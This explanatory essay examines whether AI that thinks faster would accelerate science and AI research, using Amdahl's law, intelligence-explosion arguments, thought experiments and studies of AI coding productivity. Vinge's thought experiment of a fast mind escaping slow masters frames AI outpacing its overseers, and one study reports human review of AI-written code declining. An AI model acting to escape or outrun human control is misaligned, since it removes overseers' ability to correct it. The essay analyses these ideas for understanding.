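In the spring and summer of 1957, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) gives an example in which he compared six experiments on how well people understand speech over noise. No two experimenters had defined the ratio of speech to noise in the same way, so he spent several hours on calculations to make the results comparable, and then needed only a few seconds to learn what he wanted to know.

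He proposed that computers do this preparation while people set the goals and judge the results. He called one obstacle a "speed mismatch". Computers were too fast and too expensive to sit idle while one user thought, so he expected many people to share each machine. Operators of language models do much the same when they batch requests.

If a computer had done all of Licklider's preparation instantly, he would have worked nearly seven times as fast (1/0.15), and his own judgement would then have limited his speed. He feared that his record was typical.

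In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that machines could take over the judgement too. His argument concerns how well a machine thinks rather than how fast. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpassed every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could do the same in turn, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

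Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, separates it from a "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. Suppose designers need two years of work to double the speed of computers. Once machines with human ability do the designing, they take two years over the first doubling, one year over the next, then six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

In this calculation, speed becomes infinite after four years. The philosopher David Chalmers accepts that physics rules this out, but thinks it may still allow machines far faster than people. The four-year figure also counts only the time designers spend thinking. If each new chip takes three months to manufacture, 20 generations will take at least five years.

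Good's version depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a 10% gain leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. A blog post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, suggests that designing machines may be like chess, where extra computation brings smaller and smaller improvements. On its assumptions, machine intelligence would grow barely faster than linearly.

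The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave another reason to expect acceleration in *Technological Singularity* (1993). Animals mostly adapt at the pace of natural selection, but people can try out ideas in their heads, which Vinge argues lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argues that machines able to run such trials faster still would bring a change just as large.

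Bostrom (2009) called human brain power "arguably" the chief factor limiting how fast civilisation develops. He made the claim in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that came before his book of that name.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a more modest version of the argument in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagined millions of copies of a system that was smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and worked 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He guessed that they could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. This tenfold speed-up is at the bottom of the range he gave for the machines' working speed because he expected other things to limit them.

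### Five premises

These writers differ on the details, but the argument about speed needs five premises:

1. Deliberate human thought is slow and handles one thing at a time.
2. Progress in many fields waits for that thought.
3. Machines can carry out the same steps of reasoning at least as well as people.
4. Machines don't need so many extra steps that they lose the time they gain.
5. The rest of the process, such as experiments and manufacturing, can keep up.

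If all five are true, machines can greatly speed up progress. Experiments in which people do two tasks at once support the claim about human thought, at least for choices they haven't practised.

AI researchers are divided about a stronger version of the argument, which holds that if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress would become more than ten times as fast within five years. In the survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the typical respondent gave this argument a 41 to 60% chance of being broadly correct, as in two earlier surveys since 2016. The question assumes that AI can already do the research, so the answers provide little evidence about whether machines can reason as well as people.

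### Does progress wait for thought?

Bostrom reasons that every invention and scientific theory has had to pass through a human mind. But most inventions also passed through human hands, and that doesn't show that hands set the pace. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of *Against the singularity hypothesis* explains that the neck of a bottle limits how fast liquid can leave it. Thought is a bottleneck in this sense only if speeding up thought alone would speed up the whole process.

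Imagine a scientist whose mind suddenly runs 1,000 times as fast while the world around her stays the same. If her eyes can keep up, she reads a 10,000-word paper in two and a half seconds. She could get through a million papers in a month, although to her it would feel like 80 years. Whenever she needs something from outside her own head, she has to wait:

| What she waits for | Actual time | How long it feels |
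| --- | --- | --- |
| A colleague's answer | 10 minutes | 7 days |
| A computer analysis | 1 hour | 6 weeks |
| Bacteria growing overnight | 16 hours | 1.8 years |

Hutter (2012) argues in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that a thinker who speeds up while the world around her does not has more time to reflect on each observation, and so should make better decisions. But she receives less new information per hour of thinking, and there may be a limit to what she can do with it. A simulated laboratory that ran at her speed would remove the wait for experiments, but Hutter notes that discovering new physics in a virtual world would be hard or impossible.

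A mathematician would have much less to wait for, because progress in mathematics is limited largely by the speed of thought. Andrew Wiles worked mostly alone for about seven years on his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. At 1,000 times the speed, the same work would have taken him about two and a half days.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that thinking alone can solve problems. In *Thinkism*, he argues that nobody could work out how cells age just by reading the existing research and thinking about it. Someone has to do experiments on living cells, which take days, months or years to give results. A fast simulation of a cell doesn't avoid this delay, because researchers must check it against real cells. He also claims that physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a particle collider.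 Kelly accepts that AI can speed up science, but not that discoveries would come instantly.

His point about cells is convincing, but the one about physicists goes too far. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. No one explained this properly until Einstein did so in 1915 with general relativity, so for 56 years physicists lacked an idea rather than an instrument.

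Protein folding is a more recent example. Kelly mocks a scenario in which an AI system solves it for artificial proteins in a few hours. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many natural proteins nearly as accurately as laboratory measurements, and it has since produced predictions for some 200 million. It learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over half a century. Those experiments had produced more information than people knew how to use, so better analysis could bring large, sudden gains. Whether a field is short of thought or of data can change from one decade to the next.

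### Chollet's objection

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, took a harder line in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He wrote that brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI, and that people's environment limits them more than their brains do. He argued that if intelligence mattered most, people with exceptionally high IQs would achieve equally exceptional things, and that they generally don't. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied by citing von Neumann, Newton and Einstein as counterexamples.

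*A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from MIRI, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, adds that these three had ordinary human brains, so their careers can't show what a brain 10,000 times as fast would achieve. The reply proposes a thought experiment like the fast scientist. Suppose AI researchers thought 1,000 times as fast but had to use ordinary computers. MIRI guesses that AI progress might be 50 times as fast, while making the computers 1,000 times as fast instead would probably make progress at most 5 times as fast.

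These guesses are hard to reconcile if researchers alternate between thinking and waiting for computers. A 50-fold gain from faster thinking would mean that they spend 98% of their time thinking, so faster computers could save them only 2%. The guesses make more sense if researchers can substitute thinking for computing and vice versa. MIRI expects the sped-up researchers to run smaller experiments that finish sooner, and they could plan these more carefully. Researchers with very fast computers could instead try many ideas without much thought.

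In an interview on the AI Podcast, François Chollet agrees that any problem-solving process can go faster, but says that another part of the system then becomes the bottleneck. This is closer to MIRI's view than the essay is, since MIRI also expects most of the 1,000-fold speed-up to be lost. Chollet and MIRI still disagree about how much of it would remain.

### More scientists, but not more discoveries

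If thought were the only bottleneck in science, discoveries should increase in proportion to the number of scientists. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* compared four lists of significant advances and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He guesses that the number of scientists grew by about the same factor, which would mean the total number of advances hardly changed. This is weak evidence, because he did not publish the analysis, and lists of great discoveries may include only a limited number per decade.

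He blames a shortage of attention, since scientists can't read most of what their colleagues write. Others in the discussion think earlier generations made the easier discoveries. One describes working on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The first experiments, which won a Nobel Prize, were fairly simple. A few years later, a publishable experiment might require a stack of several perfect sheets with wires in exact positions.

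A machine that reads quickly could help with the shortage of attention. If discoveries are instead getting harder to make, some of its speed would be needed to maintain the old rate of discovery.

Adding scientists also shows only the effect of more people thinking in parallel. Einstein needed geometry that Bernhard Riemann had developed some 60 years earlier, and a thousand more physicists in Riemann's day could not have used it before it existed. We therefore can't infer from the record what would happen if each step in such a chain took a tenth of the time.

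### Fifty thousand tokens against ten minutes

Whether machines can carry out the steps as well as people do depends on the kind of step. The screening program otto-SR was better than graduate-level researchers at spotting studies that belonged in a medical review, but leading models often lost track of three balls under five cups.

Small differences in reliability matter greatly in long chains of reasoning. If each step is right with probability p and nobody corrects mistakes, the chance that all n steps are right is pⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, a system that gets 99.9% of them right has a 37% chance of reaching a correct result, while one that gets 99% right has a chance of about 1 in 23,000. But if a test catches each mistake immediately and the system tries again, the 99% system needs only about 1,010 attempts to complete the 1,000 steps. Without such a test, running the system faster does not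 make its answer more likely to be right.

Machines may also need many more steps than people. Suppose an expert solves a problem in ten minutes and a model writes 50,000 tokens to reach an equally good answer. If the expert had spoken her thoughts aloud at 160 words a minute, she would have produced about 2,100 tokens, so the model uses about 23 times as many. The model would have to write about 83 tokens a second to finish in ten minutes.

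The 50,000 tokens are a pessimistic assumption. The trend in *Think Fast*, based on a model from early 2025, suggests about 6,200 tokens for a ten-minute problem. The table shows how long each number of tokens would take at the standard and fastest speeds of GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Tokens needed | At 54 tokens/s | At 750 tokens/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50,000 | 15 minutes (slower than the expert) | 67 seconds (9 times as fast) |
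| 6,200 | 2 minutes (5 times as fast) | 8 seconds (73 times as fast) |

The extra steps use up the whole speed advantage in only one of these four cases. Checking the answer can take longer than the steps themselves. If the expert spends five minutes checking the 50,000-token answer, the fast model's total time rises from 67 seconds to more than six minutes, and its advantage falls from a factor of 9 to 1.6.

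The lead may also shrink on longer problems. In *Think Fast*, a model loses a third of its lead each time the problems become ten times as long. If that trend continued, the fast model would be 9 times as fast as the expert on a ten-minute problem but only 4 times as fast on one that takes her 17 hours. Speed helps least on tasks where the number of attempts multiplies at every turn, as it did for the models that guessed their way through mazes. A 14-fold speed-up gets such a model past about two more junctions.

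### Faster, more numerous or better

A machine can outdo a person in other ways than speed. Bostrom's book describes three kinds of superintelligence:

- *Speed superintelligence* does what a human mind can do, but much faster.
- *Collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds working together. Adding more of them, or organising them better, improves it.
- *Quality superintelligence* can do intellectual work that people can't manage in practice, even if it is no faster than they are at ordinary tasks. Bostrom compares the difference to that between people and other animals.

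Suppose a library can hire either 1,000 ordinary scholars or one who works 1,000 times as fast. If the job is to translate 1,000 letters that each take an ordinary scholar a day, either choice gets it done in a day. If the job is to decipher an unknown script through 1,000 deductions, each of which takes a day's ordinary work and depends on the one before, the fast scholar still finishes in a day, but the group needs nearly three years.

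*Superintelligence 5* suggests that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can, because it can do all the members' jobs in turn and spend less time communicating. A group may have more varied knowledge, but a fast mind could try different approaches at different times. However, it would first have to learn what the group's members already know, and it couldn't visit 1,000 archives on the same day, as a large group of scholars could.

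Large groups can also achieve much less than the sum of their members' abilities. In 1999, the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against thousands of people, who discussed the position in a forum and voted on each move. Four strong players advised them, but Kasparov won. MIRI takes this as evidence that human brains combine badly, because speech carries so little information between them. Kasparov was also a better player than any of his opponents, so the game doesn't separate the effect of group size from that of individual skill.

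Copies of a language model can exchange long messages far more quickly than people. But they learned from the same text and tend to share the same blind spots, so a thousand copies offer less variety than a thousand scholars.

Vinge uses two thought experiments to separate speed from quality. In one, you are locked in your house by masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. One week of their time gives you about 19,000 years to plan an escape, and Vinge has little doubt that you would succeed. He calls a mind like this, which is only a human mind running fast, "weakly superhuman".

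In the other, Vinge imagines a dog's mind running at very high speed and asks whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would add up to any human insight. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, uses the idea to argue that speed alone won't make computers intelligent, since a fast-thinking dog is still unlikely to play chess. Hutter similarly observes that people are more intelligent than ordinary dogs, not faster.

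The prisoner and the dog both gain more time to do what they can already do. That is enough for the prisoner, who can make plans, remember which ones failed and improve them. In 2009 Bostrom wrote that better designs and learning methods might matter more than processing power, so his case did not rest on speed either.

### Can ordinary steps replace insight?

A fast but ordinary mind might make up for its lack of insight by taking more steps. The best theoretical reason to think so comes from Alan Turing, who in 1936 described a machine that reads and writes one symbol at a time. He argued that it can carry out any calculation a person can do by following rules with pencil and paper. Each step is simple enough for a person to do by hand, so if such a machine could do a genius's thinking, a patient clerk could in principle do it too.

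In practice the clerk would need far too long. One of Carlsmith's estimates for the human brain is 10^15 operations a second. At one operation a second, the clerk would need 32 million years to reproduce one second of the genius's thought. A clerk who worked a million times as fast would need 32 years. Someone would also first have to write down the rules of the genius's mind, which nobody knows.

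Evolution is a more practical example. Natural selection has no foresight, yet over billions of years it produced human brains. But it has limits that more time may not remove. MIRI points out that evolution never gave animals wheels or steel bones, because no series of small, useful changes leads to them easily. Engineers could reach such designs because they can plan several steps ahead and accept early versions that don't work.

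DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero shows how a machine can turn many ordinary steps into something like insight. It started with random moves and played 4.9 million games of Go against itself in three days. Before each move, it searched through possible continuations and usually found a better move than its neural network had first suggested. Training then taught the network to suggest the better move immediately, so the next search started from better suggestions. By the end, it was stronger than the earlier version of AlphaGo that had beaten one of the world's best players. This worked because the rules of Go always determine who has won, which gave the program a reliable sign of progress.

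Without such a sign, a thinker may not recognise a good idea even when they see it. MIRI imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in 1517. He couldn't tell that it would cool his house, because he wouldn't know how the pressure of a gas affects its temperature. Yet over the following centuries, people with brains much like his learned this by doing experiments and writing down the results for others to build on, which a dog can't do however fast it thinks.

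OpenAI's o3 results from December 2024 give some evidence of how much extra steps improve a language model's performance. The model scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI's visual puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, a gain of about 1.6 percentage points for each doubling of computation. Willison was reassured that he could still solve one of the puzzles o3 had failed, which required drawing a line between pairs of blue squares and turning every rectangle it crossed blue.

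Bostrom argues that the three kinds of superintelligence can eventually achieve the same things, because each could build the others. Fast researchers with ordinary minds, for example, could use their extra time to design a better mind. This requires a mind that can already do research, so the argument doesn't apply to a dog's mind. For a system that can do research, it is hard to know when more steps will be enough. GPT-6 Astra failed to solve most of the Erdős problems, perhaps because it needed a longer search or because it lacked an idea. We can't tell which from the failures alone.

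## What still takes time when thinking is fast

A machine that reasons as well as people but 14 times as fast would not finish every project in one-fourteenth of the time. A drug project has to wait for cells to grow and patients to recover, and a software project may have to wait for someone to read the code. The argument that human thought is the bottleneck holds only if these other steps can keep up with the faster thinking.

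### Amdahl's law

Suppose a ten-week project consists of six weeks of thinking and four weeks of waiting for experiments. If thinking becomes 14 times as fast, the six weeks shrink to three days, but the experiments still take 28 days. The project then takes 31 days instead of 70, which makes it 2.3 times as fast. Even if thinking took no time, the project would take 28 days and be 2.5 times as fast.

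The same reasoning works for any project. Call the original time 1, let f be the share spent thinking, and let thinking become s times as fast. The thinking now takes f/s and everything else still takes 1 − f, so:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

As s grows, f/s shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − f). This is *Amdahl's law*. The computer designer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that extra processors do little to speed up a program if much of it has to run serially. The formula also applies to a project that people can speed up only in part.

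| Share of the project spent thinking | Speed-up if thinking is 14 times as fast | Speed-up if thinking takes no time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 6.1 | 10 |
| 99% | 12.4 | 100 |

Each speed-up also leaves less thinking time for the next one to cut. In the ten-week project, thinking now takes three of the 31 days, so a second 14-fold speed-up would save less than three days.

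Amdahl's law limits how soon one project finishes, but a fast thinker can work on other projects while she waits. Before the speed-up, a researcher who filled every wait with other projects could finish one every 42 days on average. Afterwards she could finish one every three days, although each would still take 31 days from start to finish. Her throughput would rise 14-fold if she had 14 times as much laboratory space.

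### Changing the order of the work

The formula assumes the project involves the same work in the same order as before. A fast thinker may prefer to work differently, because thinking now takes little time compared with waiting.

She could plan more and experiment less. Suppose the four weeks consist of four week-long experiments, and that thinking twice as much would let her run only two. She then thinks for 6 days and waits for 14, so the project takes 20 days. That is 3.5 times as fast as the original, beyond the limit of 2.5.

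She could also start experiments before she knows whether she needs them. If each experiment has two possible results, and each result calls for a different next experiment, four stages involve 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 possible experiments. Running all 15 at once takes a week. If planning 15 experiments takes 15/4 times as much thinking as planning four, the whole project takes about 18 days. She pays for all 15 experiments but uses only four of the results. With ten stages she would need 1,023 experiments, and the method doesn't work if the second experiment uses cells that she has to grow in the first.

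AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected some gains of this kind in their own field, including better-designed experiments, fewer subtle bugs and quicker analysis of results. Most of the cost of a small experiment tends to be the time people spend coding it, so faster coding would make them much cheaper. The researchers were unsure how far many small experiments could replace a large one, because some new algorithms work at large scale but not small.

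### Three imaginary companies

Nobody can make a company's researchers think 50 times as fast and see what happens. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Greenblatt and Lifland suggest imagining the opposite change first. They describe three AI companies that have the same total computing power but very different staff:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
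| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Median at a leading AI company | Like a leading AI company's after rapid hiring | Like the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chips × years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 years of thinking in one calendar year. Like NormalCorp, it has 10 million chips, but the chips seem 50 times slower to its researchers, so the table lists a fiftieth as many.

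Greenblatt, who wrote most of the post, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar in size, so he infers that AutomatedCorp should make progress at least about 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, and his best guess is 20 times. Anyone who thinks slow researchers would severely hold back a company but fast ones would hardly help it has to explain why the two cases differ.

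He makes an allowance for the difficulty of dividing work among more people. If output grows as the number of workers raised to some power below 1, each extra worker adds less than the one before. SlowCorp has a fifth of NormalCorp's staff, while AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many, and he treats these as steps of equal size:

(4,000 / 800)^0.7 ≈ (200,000 / 4,000)^0.3 ≈ 3

So he counts a 50-fold increase in workers as only about a threefold increase in labour. In the comments on the post, he mentions 0.4 as around the harshest exponent he has heard of. Even with that exponent, the extra workers would increase speed about fivefold, far less than the 50-fold gain from thinking faster.

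Amdahl's law suggests one way the two steps could differ. Suppose NormalCorp spends half its time thinking and half waiting for experiments of fixed length. If its researchers became 50 times slower, the same work would take 25.5 times as long (0.5 × 50 + 0.5), but if they became 50 times faster, the work would go only about twice as fast. Someone who believes this can expect, without contradiction, that SlowCorp would fail and AutomatedCorp would gain little.

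Greenblatt discusses a similar objection using wheat, which needs both land and water. A farmer with a hundredth of the water loses most of the crop, but one with a hundred times as much gains little. He doubts that AI research is so finely balanced between thought and experiments. Its computing power had grown more than ten million-fold in the 12 years since AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network, without making researchers useless or all-important. He also imagines slow-thinking aliens asking the same question about a company like SlowCorp. They would be wrong to conclude that faster thinking wouldn't help, and people have no obvious reason to think they are better placed than the aliens. This is a fair reply to anyone who merely assumes that thought and experiments are in balance, but measuring how researchers spend their time could still show that they are.

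Several commenters on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* argue that experiments determine how fast research moves. One says the relevant number is how many experiments are close to the size of the largest models. That number did not grow ten million-fold, because the models grew too. Researchers could hardly have invented reasoning models through any number of experiments on GPT-2, a weak model from 2019. Greenblatt replies that a company could aim for smaller models. He estimates that training with a thousandth of the computation would lose a bit more than four years of algorithmic progress, which a company with very fast researchers might soon recover. He also points out that people still use some methods first developed on much smaller models.

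Another commenter thinks that SlowCorp has handicaps with no counterpart at AutomatedCorp. It has 625,000 chips per researcher and no established way to use them, and ordinary training runs last longer than the week it has. If every AI company had always been like SlowCorp, researchers would have developed training methods that finish in a day and automated much of the routine testing. SlowCorp would then still be slower than NormalCorp, but by less, and the inference about AutomatedCorp would also be weaker. Greenblatt concedes that squeezing a year into a week probably hurts researchers more than stretching it to 50 years helps them. He suggests giving SlowCorp two weeks, and asks readers to ignore problems with splitting up training runs.

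One commenter also objects that the 200,000 copies, working as a thousand research groups, might discover the same 20 things 50 times over, and that somebody would have to coordinate them. The commenter accepts most of the argument but expects progress to be 10 times as fast, not 20.

### More code than people can review

Software development gives better evidence than thought experiments, because millions of developers already work with AI and their tools record what they do. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in *pull requests* per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally checks before the team accepts it.

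*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records on 802 developers. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Not all of the increase was due to AI. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI made developers 1.46 times as productive by this measure. The exact figure is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them.

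The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. The company coped by relying less on human review:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

These shares imply that the number of pull requests with written human comments grew about 1.7-fold, much closer to the growth in reviewers than in code. He and colleagues also found that pull requests marked as AI-written took about 20% longer than others of similar size to get from the first human review to a decision.

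The company had in effect reordered its work so that less of it waited for people. Whether it lost anything depends on what the missing reviews would have caught. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before, which is reassuring, but this measure misses faults that take months to appear, and customers had tested some of the new code only briefly when the study ended.

Changing how people work took time too. A developer's output rose by only about 12% when they first used AI, and had doubled after about nine months of use. The study compares this with the computers that firms bought between the 1970s and 1990s, which raised productivity only after firms had reorganised work around them. The researchers' own company was an unusually good place to try AI, since it set no limit on spending and had many new projects. Using AI raised output by 44% in code repositories started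 since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% rise could have been chance.

A larger study followed programs further towards their users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. For those who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, the gains were:

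| What the researchers counted | Compared with no AI |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions ready for users) | 1.3 times |

Commits rose 180%, but releases rose only 30%. Each release may contain more than it used to, so the 30% figure could understate the gain. But Demirer and colleagues also found that the number of new apps in four app stores increased, while total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not. Many of the apps may have been poor, or users may need longer to find good ones, and the data can't separate these explanations.

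Demirer and colleagues summarise the pattern with an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. The number describes how easily more of one can make up for too little of the other, and at zero it can't at all. In the simplest case, where a single stage combines the two with equal weight, finished output Y is:

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

X is the amount of code and H is the human effort spent checking and releasing it, and both start at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. Amdahl's law has the same form with −1 in place of −3, so unlimited speed in one half of the work would double the output. The ceiling may be lower here because more code creates extra work for reviewers, whereas Amdahl's law assumes that the rest of the job stays the same size.

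Both studies relied on developers who chose to use AI. METR avoided that problem by running a randomised experiment in early 2025, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and the researchers decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%, but they actually took 19% longer with AI.

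METR started a follow-up study in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that ten developers from the first study took 18% less time with AI (with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more), and that new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both results are compatible with no change.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, although METR's lower rate of pay may also have put people off. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20. Others ran several AI agents at once or did something else while an agent worked, which made it hard to measure how long a task took.

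The slowdown in the first experiment is therefore weak evidence about the tools of late 2026. The developers' mistaken belief that they had become faster is harder to dismiss, because many claims about AI's effect on research rely on people's reports about their own work.

### Is AI research getting faster?

The companies that build AI systems have the most to gain from faster AI research. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic says that Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company merges, and that its engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* presents the company's data as evidence that AI is already speeding up AI development, and OpenAI has made similar claims.

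Producing eight times as much code may speed up research by much less, because other work still takes time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic, and that the company calls this a textbook example of Amdahl's law. In September 2026, Anthropic also said it had not found a sustained doubling in its pace of research that it could attribute to AI. That is consistent with the eightfold increase in code. If writing code took up less than 57% of the research time, doing it eight times as fast would not double the overall speed.

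The Decoder reports that Anthropic also describes a future in which people still set the direction but a company of 100 could do the work of 10,000 or more. By Amdahl's law, a hundredfold gain would require AI to take over or speed up at least 99% of the work, so people could no longer read most of the code.

Economists have tried to work out how strong the effect must be for AI progress to keep accelerating by itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, consider what happens if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed. Better algorithms affect the search for further improvements directly, often by using up the easy ideas. They also make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help with the search. Progress accelerates if the two effects add up to more than 1:

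a + b × c > 1

Here a is the percentage change in the rate of improvement when algorithms become 1% more efficient, leaving aside any help from AI. That help depends on c, the percentage gain in AI capability from the same 1% gain in efficiency, and b, how much each 1% gain in capability speeds up the search. If the total is 0.8, doubling the efficiency of algorithms makes improvements arrive 1.74 times as fast. That is less than double, so percentage growth slows down. If the total is 1.2, improvements arrive 2.3 times as fast and percentage growth speeds up.

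Cunningham and colleagues apply this condition to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself only if each additional point made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the actual gain since coding agents appeared at 9%, so AI can speed up research now without setting off a self-sustaining acceleration. They stress that the gain seems to be growing and that the estimate is very uncertain. The estimate relies on reported gains among AI engineers, and the developers in METR's first experiment were wrong even about whether AI had helped them.

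The gain could also shrink if something else runs short. AI systems may lack the judgement to choose promising research questions, in which case people would still have to choose them. Experiments and training need chips, and training may need more good data than companies can find.

The loop also takes time to complete, even when it is strong. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this time as a separate delay, covering the work needed to develop, train, test and deploy a better system before it can help with research. If researchers need nine months to design a model and three to train it, designing 14 times as fast shortens the cycle from 12 months to 3.6, and even instant design would still leave the three months of training.

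Forethought, a research organisation, names long training runs and limited computing power for experiments as the two major obstacles to a rapid acceleration. But it thinks that once AI can do all of the research, the gains could outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements, and that dramatically better systems might follow within months. This is consistent with the 9% estimate, which describes a period when people still did much of the work.

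### Cells, patients and concrete

Programmers can run a test in seconds, but a biologist may have to wait days for cells to grow. In good conditions, the bacterium *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes, while many human cells take about a day. Growing a million cells from one takes 20 rounds of division, or about 7 hours for *E. coli* and 20 days for the human cells. A researcher who plans ahead and starts with a thousand cells can halve the wait.

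Designing a vaccine can take up a small part of the time needed to get it authorised. In January 2020, the American company Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised the vaccine about 11 months later, on 18 December, so instant design would have brought that date forward by only two days.

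Much of the remaining time went into making the vaccine and testing it on people. In the final trial, about 30,000 volunteers received two injections, four weeks apart, of either the vaccine or a placebo. The researchers then had to wait for enough volunteers to catch the disease. If one unvaccinated volunteer in 1,000 falls ill each week, 15,000 unvaccinated volunteers produce 15 cases a week, so collecting 150 cases takes ten weeks, or five weeks with twice as many volunteers.

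Eleven months was still very fast, since vaccines had usually taken years. Companies overlapped stages of testing that normally follow one another, and factories made doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. Governments carried much of the financial risk. This reorganisation saved far more time than faster design could have, and a fast thinker might attempt the same kind of change.

Larger trials and overlapping stages don't help when the question is what happens over a given period. Nobody can learn in a month whether a vaccine still protects people after five years, however many volunteers take part. The researchers in the Swedish mammography trial likewise had to wait for cancers to appear between screenings.

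Researchers can sometimes measure an early sign instead, such as the level of antibodies in the blood. AI might find better early signs in data from old trials, and so shorten future ones. But researchers first have to check that the sign predicts the outcome patients care about, which takes at least one long study.

Building things is slow for other reasons. Engineers usually judge the strength of concrete 28 days after pouring it. CERN's member states approved the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, in 1994, and it produced its first beam in 2008, although its tunnel already existed. Some of those 14 years went on design, which machines could shorten, but workers also had to make, install and test thousands of large magnets. Chip factories and power lines also take years to build, so AI companies depend on slow construction for more computing power. Amodei guessed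 that biology would speed up only about tenfold because of delays like these.

Laws and institutions also add waits. The US Food and Drug Administration aims to decide on an ordinary new drug within ten months of accepting the application, and on a priority drug within six. AI could help officials read the evidence sooner, and governments could change the deadlines. Other waits exist because people need the time. An AI system could sort through a thousand objections to a new power line in minutes, but residents along the route would still need weeks to study the plans and write their objections.
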